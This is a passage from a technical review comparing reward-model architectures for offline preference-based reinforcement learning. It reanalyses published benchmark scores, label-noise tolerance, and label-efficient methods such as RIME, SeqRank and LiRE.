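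Because PrefMMT is the one-expert version of the same network, comparing the two involves fewer confounds than most comparisons in this field. Going from one expert to four raised the average locomotion score by about 7 points. However, four experts have more weights than one, and averaging several networks tends to reduce errors even if all the annotators agree on the criteria. Fixing each expert's share at 1/4 would show how much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from the router. Yuan and colleagues report that the gain was negligible with labels from ten annotators and substantial with a hundred. This would be expected if the experts capture different standards, but a larger pool also brings noisier labels, and averaging helps with those too.

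## Which architecture does best on locomotion and other control tasks?

Transformers have the highest average score in most published comparisons, often by a wide margin. On locomotion tasks, much of that margin comes from a single dataset, on which studies report opposite results. On robot-arm tasks, the MLP, the LSTM and the original Preference Transformer score about the same. The transformer's best results are in AntMaze, where it clearly beat the MLP in one study and in a rerun of that study, but only tied with it in another.

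Most of the direct comparisons come from four papers. Kim and colleagues tested the MLP, the LSTM and their Preference Transformer, and Zhao and colleagues repeated that comparison with PrefMMT added. In *Uni-RLHF*, the only one of the four papers that did not propose a new architecture, Yuan and colleagues tested an MLP against their own version of the Preference Transformer. *PrefMoE*, whose first author is a different Yuan, comes from the group behind PrefMMT, so it is not an independent check on that model.

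### Average scores on locomotion

All four papers used the offline procedure with IQL as the policy learner. Uni-RLHF also tried Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated value of actions that aren't in the dataset, and TD3BC, which adds an imitation term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. The table gives average normalised scores.

| Study and source of labels | Labels per dataset | Runs | Policy learner | MLP | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Newer transformers |
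|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, human | 100 or 500 | 8 | IQL | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | – |
| Kim and colleagues, scripted | 100 or 500 | 8 | IQL | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, human | 100 | 5 | IQL | 69.5 | 66.9 | 83.0 | PrefMMT 88.3 |
| Uni-RLHF, crowd | 2,000 | 3 | IQL | 73.3 | – | 69.1 | – |
| Uni-RLHF, crowd | 2,000 | 3 | CQL | 50.1 | – | 55.7 | – |
| Uni-RLHF, crowd | 2,000 | 3 | TD3BC | 51.9 | – | 71.8 | – |
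| PrefMoE, crowd | 2,000 | 5 | IQL | 60.7 | – | – | PrefMMT 77.4, PrefMoE 83.5 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the papers averaged over different datasets. Kim et al. and Zhao et al. used four Hopper and Walker2d datasets, while PrefMoE used six datasets and Uni-RLHF used nine, both including HalfCheetah. PrefMoE reports an average of 84.3, but its six scores average 83.5, so using four experts instead of one improves the average by 6.1 points rather than the reported 6.9.

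IQL trained on the true reward scored 84.4. With human labels, the Preference Transformer of Kim and colleagues came within a point of that score, while the LSTM fell 13 points short and the MLP 22.

With scripted labels, the LSTM did best and the other two performed equally well. Those labels follow a Markovian reward, which an MLP can represent, so memory should not help. Kim and colleagues point out that a sequence model can also learn such a reward by ignoring the history in its input. They suggest that history may still help it produce a reward that is easier to learn from.

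The LSTM's lead with scripted labels depends on one dataset, Hopper medium-expert, where it scored 86.0 and the transformer 39.1. Both scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 38 and 29. On the other three datasets, the transformer averaged 93.8 and the LSTM 85.5.

### How much one dataset matters

Hopper medium-replay, a dataset recorded while a one-legged robot was trained to a mediocre level, affects the average even more. The next table shows the transformer's average lead over the MLP with and without this dataset. Negative numbers mean the MLP was ahead. For the PrefMoE results, the transformer is PrefMMT.

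| Comparison | Lead on all locomotion datasets | Lead without Hopper medium-replay |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, human labels | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Kim and colleagues, scripted labels | 0.5 | −9.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 13.5 | 4.9 |
| Uni-RLHF, IQL | −4.2 | 3.3 |
| Uni-RLHF, CQL | 5.5 | −0.2 |
| Uni-RLHF, TD3BC | 19.9 | 20.4 |
| PrefMoE | 16.7 | 9.8 |

Removing this dataset changes which model leads in three of the seven comparisons. The dataset also accounts for most of Kim and colleagues' headline result. On their other three datasets, the transformer's largest lead was 11.2 points, on Hopper medium-expert, which is less than its standard error of about 15. The two models were within 2 points on both Walker2d datasets. On Walker2d medium-expert, all three architectures scored between 108 and 111, so that dataset hardly distinguishes them.

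The Preference Transformer's typical lead of 3 to 5 points with IQL may reflect a small real advantage, but the variation between runs is too large to confirm it. Only the TD3BC comparison shows a large lead that doesn't depend on Hopper medium-replay, and that lead depends on the source of the labels. With scripted labels, the MLP beat the transformer by 74.8 to 63.3.

### Opposite results on Hopper medium-replay

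These are the IQL scores on the disputed dataset, with standard deviations across runs.

| Study and source of labels | True reward | MLP | LSTM | Preference Transformer | PrefMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, human | 83.1 ± 15.8 | 11.6 ± 30.3 | 57.9 ± 40.6 | 84.5 ± 4.1 | – |
| Kim and colleagues, scripted | 83.1 ± 15.8 | 62.8 ± 9.4 | 72.3 ± 0.0 | 94.2 ± 6.1 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, human | 58.3 ± 17.4 | 29.7 ± 4.0 | 51.1 ± 8.2 | 69.2 ± 0.2 | 84.4 ± 2.5 |
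| Uni-RLHF, crowd | 97.4 ± 6.4 | 87.1 ± 6.1 | – | 22.7 ± 0.8 | – |
| Uni-RLHF, scripted | 97.4 ± 6.4 | 70.1 ± 14.3 | – | 64.4 ± 21.5 | – |
| PrefMoE, crowd | – | 27.5 ± 4.5 | – | – | 78.6 ± 3.2 |

The MLP scored 73 points lower than the transformer in the first study but 64 points higher in Uni-RLHF. However, its average of 11.6 in the first study is misleading. Scores can hardly fall below 0, so that average, with a standard deviation of 30.3 over eight runs, fits seven runs near 0 and one near 87. The MLP seems to have failed completely in most runs and matched the transformer in one, where it also scored about the same as in Uni-RLHF.

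Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict.

Chance variation between runs is not the main cause, even though there were only three runs. Uni-RLHF's transformer scored within about a point of 22.7 every time, so something common to all its runs made it fail. However, within each study, every run on a dataset used the same labels, so the deviations show how much results change with the random seed but not how much they would change with new labels.

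The source of the labels matters, because Kim and colleagues' MLP improved from 11.6 to 62.8 when a script replaced the human judges. The number of labels probably matters too, because Uni-RLHF's MLP scored 42.8 with 100 randomly chosen pairs instead of 2,000. But neither can explain why PrefMoE's MLP scored only 27.5, because it used Uni-RLHF's crowd labels. With the same labels and policy-learning method, the MLP scores in the two papers differ by 60 points.

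Segment length may have contributed to the difference between Kim and colleagues' results and Uni-RLHF's, but not to the one between Uni-RLHF and PrefMoE, which used the same segments. Kim and colleagues showed people 100-step segments, while Uni-RLHF used 200-step segments. Unless the sampler joins two episodes, a 200-step segment can only come from an episode that lasted at least that long. Longer segments may therefore leave out the early falls that make up much of a poorly performing robot's training data, and the reward model would have to extrapolate to score them.

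The two studies used different MLP reward models. Kim and colleagues trained one network with two hidden layers, while Uni-RLHF averaged the outputs of three networks, each with three hidden layers and a tanh function that kept its output between −1 and 1. Averaging usually makes a learned reward steadier, and Uni-RLHF's transformer was a single network, so its comparison may have favoured the MLP.

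However, one of PrefMoE's baselines, RIME, casts doubt on this explanation. RIME filters out suspect labels and used three MLPs with nearly the same design as Uni-RLHF's, including the tanh outputs, but it scored only 44.8. The filter may have removed useful labels, but that probably wouldn't explain a loss of 42 points, since the filter raised the average on these tasks above the plain MLP's.

**Policy learner.** Even with the true reward, IQL scored 58, 83 and 97 in three papers, so the code or settings for learning a policy account for a large part of the spread. In Uni-RLHF, scores also varied widely with the choice of policy learner. With the same crowd labels and MLP design, the score on this dataset was 87.1 with IQL, 25.8 with TD3BC and 1.8 with CQL. The transformer scored 22.7, 41.4 and 53.0, reversing the order of the three learners.

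Preference labels don't determine the zero point of the learned reward. If nearly every learned reward on Hopper is negative, the agent does best by falling at once to end the episode, and it scores near 0. A shifted zero point could therefore make the agent fail completely even when the reward model ranks behaviour well. This would also explain why Kim and colleagues' MLP appears to have either failed or succeeded, with few results in between.

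The studies scaled the reward differently. Kim and colleagues' published rescaling formula subtracts the return of the best trajectory from the reward at each step. As written, it would make most rewards negative whenever that return is large and positive, although their code may do something else. An easy way to test whether scaling explains the disagreement would be to add different constants to the learned rewards and retrain the policy. Scaling can't fully explain it, because Walker2d episodes also end with a fall and the IQL scores on Walker2d disagree much less.

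**Printing errors.** Some of Uni-RLHF's numbers are suspect. Its IQL score for the transformer with scripted labels on this dataset, 64.42 ± 21.52, is identical to its TD3BC score with the true reward, so one was probably copied by mistake. The table with the 100-label result has similar duplicates in its AntMaze row. These duplicates are a reason not to base a conclusion on any single crowd-label score, though they don't show that those scores are wrong.

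No single explanation fits all the results. Running the reward models from Uni-RLHF and PrefMoE through the same IQL code would help most. If the 60-point gap between their MLPs disappeared, the cause would be the policy learning. If the gap remained, the cause would be how the two groups trained their reward models or scaled the outputs.

### Is the transformer better on average in Uni-RLHF?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the transformer is more stable than the MLP and better on average, particularly when the true reward is sparse. They suggest that it captures key events in a way closer to human judgement. Their locomotion average with IQL contradicts the claim about averages, so all their results with crowd labels are worth checking. Each cell in the table gives the MLP's score first and the transformer's second. Adroit is a set of tasks in which a simulated hand turns a pen, opens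 a door or hammers a nail.

| Policy learner | Locomotion, 9 datasets | AntMaze, 6 datasets | Adroit, 9 datasets | All 24 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 73.3 / 69.1 | 55.9 / 56.1 | 49.3 / 54.1 | 60.0 / 60.2 |
| CQL | 50.1 / 55.7 | 37.1 / 50.1 | 40.2 / 42.2 | 43.1 / 49.2 |
| TD3BC | 51.9 / 71.8 | 23.8 / 25.4 | 1.8 / 5.6 | 26.1 / 35.4 |

The transformer leads in eight of the nine domain averages, so the claim is mostly right as a count. But with IQL, the best and most consistent of the three policy learners, the overall scores are nearly equal, at 60.0 and 60.2. The transformer has a sizeable lead with IQL only on Adroit, and most of that lead comes from one dataset of expert hammering. The transformer scored 126.5 on that dataset, while the MLP scored 91.2 ± 62.3, which would fit two runs near 127 and one that failed.

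The choice of reward model therefore made a clear difference only with the weaker policy learners. One possible reason is that CQL and TD3BC are more sensitive to errors in the reward, and the transformer's errors happened to harm their performance less. A practitioner who already uses IQL would gain little from switching to the transformer.

The CQL results support the sparse-reward part of the claim, with a 13-point lead in AntMaze. The leads with IQL and TD3BC are 0.2 and 1.7 points. The TD3BC result is uninformative because TD3BC scored close to zero in the medium and large mazes even with the true reward. The largest lead overall is on locomotion, where the true reward is dense.

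The evidence on stability is mixed too. The transformer's scores varied less between runs than the MLP's in 12 of the 27 combinations of locomotion dataset and policy learner. The MLP had the three largest deviations, at 59, 41 and 36 points, so the transformer was less prone to extreme swings but not more consistent in general. A low deviation can also mean consistent failure. On Walker2d medium-replay with CQL, for example, the transformer scored 1.8 in every run.

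### AntMaze

The next table compares the architectures on tasks other than locomotion, using IQL and human labels. The AntMaze results cover the medium and large mazes. The Robosuite and Meta-World results are success rates.

| Tasks and study | True reward | MLP | LSTM | Preference Transformer | PrefMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, Kim and colleagues | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | – |
| AntMaze, Zhao and colleagues | 48.8 | 17.3 | 9.4 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
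| AntMaze, Uni-RLHF | 52.9 | 51.7 | – | 51.1 | – |
| AntMaze, two "play" datasets, PrefMoE | – | 25.6 | – | – | 48.6 |
| Robosuite, Kim and colleagues | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | – |
| Meta-World, Zhao and colleagues | 62.6 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 73.1 |

Kim and colleagues' AntMaze results are stronger evidence for the transformer than their locomotion results, because the transformer's lead in AntMaze doesn't depend on one dataset. The transformer beat the MLP by 14 to 46 points in all four mazes, and each lead was at least about three times its standard error. With scripted labels, the average lead was similar at 24 points, but almost all of it came from the two "diverse" datasets. On the "play" datasets, the two models were within about 2 points of each other.

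Kim and colleagues also watched pairs of anonymised ant trajectories, one from an agent trained with the transformer and one from an agent trained with the MLP or LSTM, and chose the better one. They rated the transformer's agents higher than both of the others. This comparison is useful because the benchmark score measures only whether the ant arrived. However, the judges were the authors themselves, and they skipped pairs in which both ants failed equally.

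The study by Zhao and colleagues is a partial rerun of the one by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues collected 100 labels for each medium maze, and Zhao and colleagues used 100 of those labels per task, so the labels should be identical. The Preference Transformer's scores changed little, from 70 and 65 originally to 67 and 62 in the rerun. But in the medium maze with "play" data, the LSTM's score dropped from 63 to 15, while the MLP's rose from 31 to 49. The LSTM's second place in the original averages therefore looks unreliable.

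In Uni-RLHF, the difference between the MLP and the transformer disappears. Its MLP was an average of three networks and was trained on 20 times as many labels in the medium mazes and twice as many in the large ones, with each label covering a segment twice as long. More labels could well help an MLP learn how good each part of the maze is, because the ant's state includes its position.

PrefMoE again conflicts with Uni-RLHF on the same crowd labels in the large maze with "play" data, where its MLP scored 6.4, compared with 49.9 in Uni-RLHF. PrefMoE attributes the low score to the MLP's lack of memory, arguing that the value of a step depends on the direction and efficiency of the ant's whole path. But the current state already includes the ant's position and velocity, and Uni-RLHF's result indicates that a per-step reward can be good enough for this maze. The MLP results therefore conflict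 on more than the one Hopper dataset, which makes chance on that dataset a less likely explanation.

The PrefMoE paper also contradicts itself about the medium maze with "play" data. It states that PrefMMT narrowly beat PrefMoE there, and attributes this to a simpler maze leaving less disagreement for the four experts to capture. But its table gives PrefMoE a score of 65.1 and PrefMMT 60.4. Either the table or the explanation is wrong, so this maze is poor evidence about when several experts help.

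### Robot arms

In Kim and colleagues' Robosuite tasks, a simulated arm lifts a cube or moves a can to a bin. One skilled operator recorded half of the datasets, and six operators of varying skill recorded the others. The transformer beat the MLP by an average of less than 2 points, well within the variation between runs, and by 0.3 points with scripted labels. The LSTM did worse than both, mainly because it succeeded in only 31% of attempts at the can task with the six operators' data, compared with 48% for the MLP and 51% for the transformer.

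On four Meta-World tasks, Zhao and colleagues found that the MLP, the LSTM and the Preference Transformer scored within a point of one another. Taranovic and colleagues, who used different Meta-World tasks and a different learning method, similarly found that their MLP did at least as well as their transformer.

Reading the whole segment was therefore not enough to improve these results. Only PrefMMT did clearly better, with an average success rate of 73%, about 10 points higher than with the true reward. Its lead came from sweeping an object into a hole, opening a drawer and pressing a button. The MLP scored highest on closing a window, with 75.4 to PrefMMT's 74.4. PrefMMT's overall lead may be due as much to its greater depth as to its separate treatment of states and actions.

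PrefMoE reports average success rates of 62.7 for the MLP, 73.4 for PrefMMT and 74.6 for its own model on five Meta-World tasks. On the three tasks in both papers, the averages for the MLP and PrefMMT match the earlier ones after rounding, so PrefMoE probably reused those results instead of running the models again, and they add little new support for PrefMMT. PrefMoE's lead over PrefMMT is smaller than the deviations on most individual tasks.

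A higher task score doesn't always mean a closer match to human preferences. Zhao and colleagues took the four tasks across their benchmarks where another reward model had outscored PrefMMT, and compared both models' predictions with human choices on 50 new pairs of trajectories. On all four tasks, PrefMMT's predictions correlated better with the human choices than the higher-scoring model's did. The test is too small to establish that PrefMMT generally models human preferences better, but it suggests that a difference of a few points in benchmark score may come from how well the reward suits IQL rather than how accurately it reflects the labels.

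### Matching the transformer without a reward network

A method with no reward network at all may explain part of the pattern. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, argue that for a fixed policy, the action-value function Q contains the same information as the reward, so there is no need to learn both. Ordinary Q-learning computes Q from the reward. Their method, IPL, turns the equation round and computes the reward from Q:

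r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)],

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over possible next states. If Q(s, a) is 8, the expected value of the next state is 7 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 8 − 6.93 = 1.07.

IPL adds up these implied rewards over each segment and puts the totals into the usual Bradley–Terry model. The preference loss then updates Q directly. The algorithm alternates between this update and an ordinary offline learning step that improves the estimate of V. IPL does not need a reward network. The standard approach can involve four networks (two for Q, one for the policy and one for the reward), and errors in the reward carry over to the other networks.

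The preference labels don't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 0.1 to every step's reward doesn't change the preference loss for segments of equal length, but with γ = 0.99 it raises Q by 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in a task that never ends. Q could therefore keep rising without settling. Hejna and Sadigh prevent this by adding a penalty on the squared implied rewards to the loss, which keeps the rewards near zero and gives the loss a single minimum. The penalty also controls the zero point, which may have caused trouble on Hopper medium-replay.

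"Inverse Preference Learning: Preference-based RL without a Reward Function" reports that IPL is competitive with transformer-based rewards on offline benchmarks with real human labels, and that its results vary less between runs. It also reports that IPL does better than the standard approach with an explicit reward model when the number of network weights is kept to a minimum.

IPL's implied reward has no memory of earlier steps. If a method without memory can match the Preference Transformer, the transformer's advantage on those benchmarks need not come from reading the history. It could instead come from a steadier reward, or from a scale that suits the policy learner. IPL can't separate those explanations because it changes both how the policy learns and how the reward is represented. A more direct test would add IPL's penalty to an ordinary MLP reward model and leave IQL unchanged.

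Zhao and colleagues also tested Contrastive Preference Learning, which trains a policy directly on the preference labels without a reward model, but it did less well. They left out its usual pretraining step so that it used only preference data. With 100 labels per task, it averaged 72 on locomotion, 28 in AntMaze and 38 in Meta-World, where even the MLP reached 63. On Hopper medium-replay, however, it scored 83.6, higher than the MLP, the LSTM and the Preference Transformer in the same study.

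## How many labels does each architecture need, and how much error can it bear?

A larger reward model can represent more kinds of preference, but it can also memorise a few hundred labels instead of learning from them. A network that has memorised its labels tends to be overconfident about new pairs. Suppose it always gives one segment a probability of 0.99 and picks the right one in 85% of new pairs. Its average loss is then 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 4.61 = 0.70, slightly worse than the 0.69 from giving each segment a probability of 0.5.

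On this reasoning, an MLP should do better when labels are scarce or unreliable, and a transformer should overtake it as good labels accumulate. The published results partly support this pattern for unreliable labels but don't show it for scarce ones.

### Weights and label budgets

On Hopper, Kim and colleagues' MLP has about 70,000 weights, while the attention matrices alone in their Preference Transformer have about 390,000. If the transformer's feed-forward network is four times as wide as the embedding, it adds 520,000, for a total of roughly 0.9 million. That width is usual, but the paper doesn't state it.

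If each layer of PrefMMT's two three-layer encoders has the same dimensions as in the Preference Transformer, the encoders alone have 4.7 million weights.

| Model | Estimated weights on Hopper | Labels per Hopper dataset | Weights per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 70,000 | 100 or 500 | 700 or 140 |
| Preference Transformer | 0.9 million | 100 or 500 | 9,000 or 1,800 |
| PrefMMT | at least 4.7 million | 100 | at least 47,000 |
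| PrefMoE | more than PrefMMT | 2,000 | at least 2,400 |

Even the MLP has far more weights than labels, so any of these networks could memorise its training set. Regularisation and the length of training therefore matter at least as much as size. Kim and colleagues always trained for the same number of steps, so with 100 labels the network processed each pair about 25,600 times. In the PrefMoE paper, Yuan and colleagues held back a tenth of their 2,000 pairs and kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on the held-back pairs. This guards against memorisation better, but a tenth of 100 labels is only ten pairs, too few to choose a version reliably.

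The label budgets are so small because labeling takes people's time. Kim and colleagues spent one to two hours on the 1,000 labels for a large AntMaze dataset, about 4 to 7 seconds per label. They report at most ten minutes for the 500 labels on Hopper medium-replay, which can't be right if people watched every clip at normal speed. Showing 500 pairs of three-second clips takes at least 25 minutes, even side by side. They also report one to two hours for the 100 labels on medium-expert, so they may have swapped the times for the two kinds of dataset.

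### Do sequence models need more labels?

Zhao and colleagues reused Kim and colleagues' human labels, but only 100 per task, even in the large mazes, where the original study had 1,000. Comparing the two papers' scores, averaged over the two large AntMaze datasets, gives a rough idea of how each architecture performs with a tenth of the labels.

| Source of reward | Original study, 1,000 labels | Rerun, 100 labels |
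|---|---|---|
| True reward (no labels) | 46.6 | 33.9 |
| MLP | 15.1 | 4.9 |
| LSTM | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Preference Transformer | 31.0 | 17.4 |
| PrefMMT | – | 39.8 |

The score with the true reward doesn't depend on labels, yet it fell by 12.7 points, so differences in how the two groups trained their policies could account for much of the drop in the other rows. As a share of the true-reward score, the Preference Transformer fell from 67% to 51% and the MLP from 32% to 14%. PrefMMT, the largest of the four networks, did best with 100 labels, so these results give no evidence that a small network is safer when labels are scarce.

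The MLP may instead gain the most from extra labels. With 2,000 crowd labels per dataset, it tied with the transformer on AntMaze in *Uni-RLHF*. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compared both networks on eight Meta-World robot-arm tasks, with IQL as the policy learner. With 500 scripted labels, the average success rate was 40.4% for the MLP and 40.9% for the Preference Transformer. With 1,000, the MLP's rate rose to 43.8% and the transformer's fell to 38.7%.

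The transformer probably didn't get worse, since its results on single tasks varied by up to 25 points between runs. Memory also couldn't help much, because the labels were scripted. The experiment does suggest that the transformer's extra weights did little harm at 500 labels. In PrefMoE's experiments, however, the MLP stayed far behind PrefMMT even with 2,000 crowd labels. None of these comparisons varies only the number of labels across a wide range for both kinds of network.

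Earlier studies also found that offline learners can produce good policies on D4RL even when every reward is zero, random or the negative of the true one, which led Choi and colleagues to build new datasets. Offline learners stay close to the recorded behaviour, which is often good enough by itself. A model that scores well on D4RL with 100 labels may therefore have learned little from them.

On the new Meta-World datasets, IQL averaged 86% success with the true reward, about twice its average with either learned reward. When Choi and colleagues varied the number of labels from 50 to 2,000 on three of the tasks, the ordinary MLP never reached 50% success on any of them. IPL, which has no reward network and had matched transformers on older benchmarks, averaged only 24% on the eight tasks with 500 labels. Its earlier results are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that a sequence model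 is unnecessary.

### What random errors do to the labels

If 90% of labels for a given kind of pair favour the better segment, reversing 30% of all labels at random lowers that share to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. With unlimited labels, a network would still learn the right order, but with smaller differences between the scores.

Wrong labels do much more damage when there are few labels. A label that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a label that is always right, so it takes about eight such labels to replace one clean one. A network that can memorise its training set will also fit the wrong labels.

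Yuan and colleagues tested tolerance to label errors on six locomotion datasets by reversing a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the crowd labels, in addition to any mistakes the crowd had already made. They compared PrefMMT and PrefMoE with RIME's filtered MLP ensemble.

| Model | Score with no added errors | Average loss per extra 10% | Score with 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIME (offline version) | 67.3 | 2.5 | 59.8 |
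| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 6.8 | 57.0 |
| PrefMoE | 84.3 (83.5 from its own table) | 3.4 | about 74 |

RIME overtook PrefMMT at 20% label error and was 2.8 points ahead at 30%. This fits the idea that bad labels hurt large sequence models more, but RIME differs from PrefMMT in both its network and its filter. Training PrefMMT with the same filter would show which of the two matters. Size can't be the whole explanation, because PrefMoE has more weights than PrefMMT and its performance fell half as much.

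Yuan and colleagues think that PrefMoE's router can send pairs with corrupted labels to a general-purpose expert, which protects the specialised ones. However, the router's only input is the trajectory, which contains no information about whether its label was later reversed at random. Averaging the four experts is a likelier reason for the smaller loss. For comparison, Early and colleagues' best LSTM tolerated about 30% swapped labels on most measures, but it had thousands of exact returns to learn from.

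### How RIME filters labels

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) relies on the observation that neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions. Early in training, a label that contradicts a confident prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong than one that agrees with it.

The filter first works out how large the loss on a wrong label should be. Let ρ be the highest loss on any label that the filter trusted in the last update. The network gave each of those labels a probability of at least e^−ρ, so it would have given the reversed label at most 1 − e^−ρ. The loss on a reversed label is then at least

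−log(1 − e^−ρ) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.2, trusted labels have a probability of at least 0.82, so a reversed label would have a probability of at most 0.18 and a loss of at least 1.71. The threshold is this minimum loss plus a safety margin, because unfamiliar behaviour also raises the loss on correct labels. The margin is β times the standard deviation of the losses, and β shrinks from 3 to 1 during training. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the threshold would fall from 3.2 to 2.2.

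The filter then sorts the labels into three groups:

- If the loss is below the threshold, the network trains on the label.
- If the loss is between the threshold and 6.9, the network ignores the label for now.
- If the loss is above 6.9, which means the network gave the label a probability below 0.001, the network trains on the reversed label.

A network that starts out wrong may discard the labels that could correct it. Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk with a warm start. Before receiving any labels, the reward model learns to predict how unusual each state is while the agent explores. With 30% of labels wrong on a simulated walking task, the full method reached a return of 741. With the filter but no warm start, it reached 457, only slightly more than the 431 it reached with neither. Yuan and colleagues don't mention a warm start in their offline version, so that version may be weaker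 than the original.

The filter can also discard labels that are correct but surprising. In the PrefMoE experiments, it raised the MLP's locomotion average from 60.7 to 67.3. It left the Meta-World average unchanged but lowered the score on three of the five tasks. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the Meta-World labels were already consistent, so the filter mostly removed close comparisons. They say it did the same harm on most of the medium-expert locomotion datasets, but in their table it matches the plain MLP on two of these and beats it by 10 points on the third.

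### More labels or better labels

Filtering reduces the need for extra labels but doesn't remove it. Cheng and colleagues measured this in an online loop like that of Christiano and colleagues.

| Task | 10% wrong | 30% wrong | 30% wrong, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return (500 labels) | 909 | 493 | 741 |
| Button press, success (10,000 labels) | 99.9% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

Doubling the labels recovered more than half of the loss on both tasks. These label counts aren't comparable to those of the offline studies, because the agent here keeps producing new behaviour that needs judging.

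Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to compare clips of Hopper. The students knew only that the robot should do backflips. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, but the agent still learned to do consecutive backflips. If these disagreements had been random errors, the 100 labels would have carried only about 3 bits of information in total. The students were therefore probably judging by a fairly consistent standard that differed from the expert's formula, and a disagreement rate of this kind overstates how noisy the labels are.

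### Ten annotators or a hundred

Differences in annotators' standards become a problem when many people label the same dataset. Yuan and colleagues retrained their models on labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 crowd workers while keeping the total number of pairs the same. As the number of annotators grew, PrefMoE's locomotion score hardly changed but PrefMMT's fell, leaving PrefMoE about 7 points ahead at 100 annotators. The plain MLP's score fell only modestly.

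PrefMoE's small lead on Meta-World fits this pattern, since only ten people labelled those tasks.

RIME's filter doesn't solve the problem because it targets isolated mistakes, whereas people with a different standard produce many labels that agree with one another. For a fixed budget, a single transformer may learn more from a few consistent annotators than from a crowd. But these scores measure performance on the benchmark's own reward, so a model trained on a few annotators' labels may score well without fairly representing the crowd's preferences.

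### Reusing comparisons with SeqRank

Another way to save labels is to get more training pairs from each one. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SeqRank, which reuses clips that people have already judged. If a person prefers A to B and B to C, the method adds the pair A over C without asking anyone to compare them.

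SeqRank has a sequential version, which compares each new clip with the one before it, and a root version, which compares it with the best clip so far. Suppose six clips arrive with true scores of 2, 5, 1, 8, 6 and 4. Both versions use five comparisons. In the sequential version, 8 beats 6 and 6 beats 4, so we can infer that 8 beats 4, which brings the total to six ranked pairs. In the root version, 8 beats 5, which had already beaten 2 and 1, so we can infer that 8 beats both of those too, which brings the total to seven.

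For long sequences in random order, Hwang and colleagues proved that the sequential version yields 1.392 pairs per label on average and the root version yields 2. They describe this as at least 39.2% higher feedback efficiency, but that figure counts pairs per label and doesn't mean an agent needs 39.2% fewer labels to reach the same performance. The inferred pairs contain no new judgements and are wrong whenever the person's preferences don't form a consistent order.

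Hwang and colleagues account for the dependence between pairs from one ranking in a generalisation bound, an upper limit on how badly the reward model can do on new pairs:

loss on new pairs ≤ loss on training pairs + C√((Δ + 1)/S).

Here S is the total number of training pairs, including inferred ones, and Δ is the largest number of other pairs that any one pair depends on. C stands for the remaining terms, which grow with the number of clips in each round. Independent pairs have Δ = 0. SeqRank increases S, which tightens the bound, but it also increases Δ, especially in the root version, where one winning clip can appear in most comparisons.

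With more rounds of labels, the root version's bound shrinks at the same rate as the bound for independent pairs, and the sequential version's shrinks more slowly. The theory therefore doesn't show that SeqRank generalises better. It also assumes error-free labels and a linear reward on fixed features, so it can't show whether an MLP or a transformer needs fewer labels.

The experiments are more favourable. On five locomotion tasks with scripted labels, the root version's total return was 29.0% higher than with independent pairs for the same number of labels. Most of that gain came from a four-legged walking task, where the return rose from 354 to 729. Without that task, the gain was 13%. In a user study, participants rated their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5 for the root version and 2.20 for independent pairs, and said it was convenient to compare each clip with their favourite.

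### Ranked lists and a different score

Choi and colleagues extend this idea with LiRE (listwise reward estimation), which builds a complete ranking by binary search. The person compares each new clip with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it reaches its place. Clips that the person judges equal share a place.

By default, LiRE starts a new list after every 100 labels, because each new clip takes more comparisons to place as a list grows. On the Meta-World tasks, 500 labels covered about 240 clips and produced about 5,700 training pairs. With independent pairs, the same number of labels covers 1,000 clips but produces only 500 training pairs.

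LiRE also changes the Bradley–Terry formula. In place of the exponential, it uses the summed reward itself as a segment's strength:

P = R(σ¹) / [R(σ¹) + R(σ²)],

with every step's reward between 0 and 2. Only the ratio of the two sums now counts. To predict a preference with probability 0.75, the model needs a gap of 4 if the weaker segment scores 2, and a gap of 20 if it scores 10. This stretches the differences between good segments, which Choi and colleagues think makes it easier for the agent to tell the best behaviour from the merely decent.

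They tested the two changes separately with a per-step network and 500 labels. These are average success rates on closing a box, turning a dial and pulling a lever.

| Training pairs | Exponential score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37.0 | 52.9 |
| From ranked lists | 48.8 | 75.4 |

Both changes helped, and together they doubled the success rate. Across all eight tasks, LiRE averaged 74.8% with 500 labels, while the ordinary MLP averaged 43.8% with 1,000. Replacing the MLP with a transformer changed the 500-label average by only half a point. On these tasks, the method of collecting and scoring comparisons mattered far more than the choice of network.

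LiRE also outperformed SeqRank when both used the linear score, by 74.8% to 61.8%. However, Choi and colleagues describe SeqRank as comparing each clip with the previous one, so they seem not to have tested its stronger root version.

A wrong answer early in the binary search puts a clip in the wrong half of the list and corrupts many pairs. LiRE nevertheless lost less performance than independent pairs when Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the answers. On the lever task, it did better with 30% wrong than independent pairs did with none, even though both used the linear score. LiRE is more sensitive to ties than to wrong answers. Doubling the largest difference that the scripted teacher counted as a tie nearly eliminated LiRE's advantage over independent pairs on one task. LiRE would probably also help less with people who often can't choose between clips.

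### Learning from unlabelled behaviour

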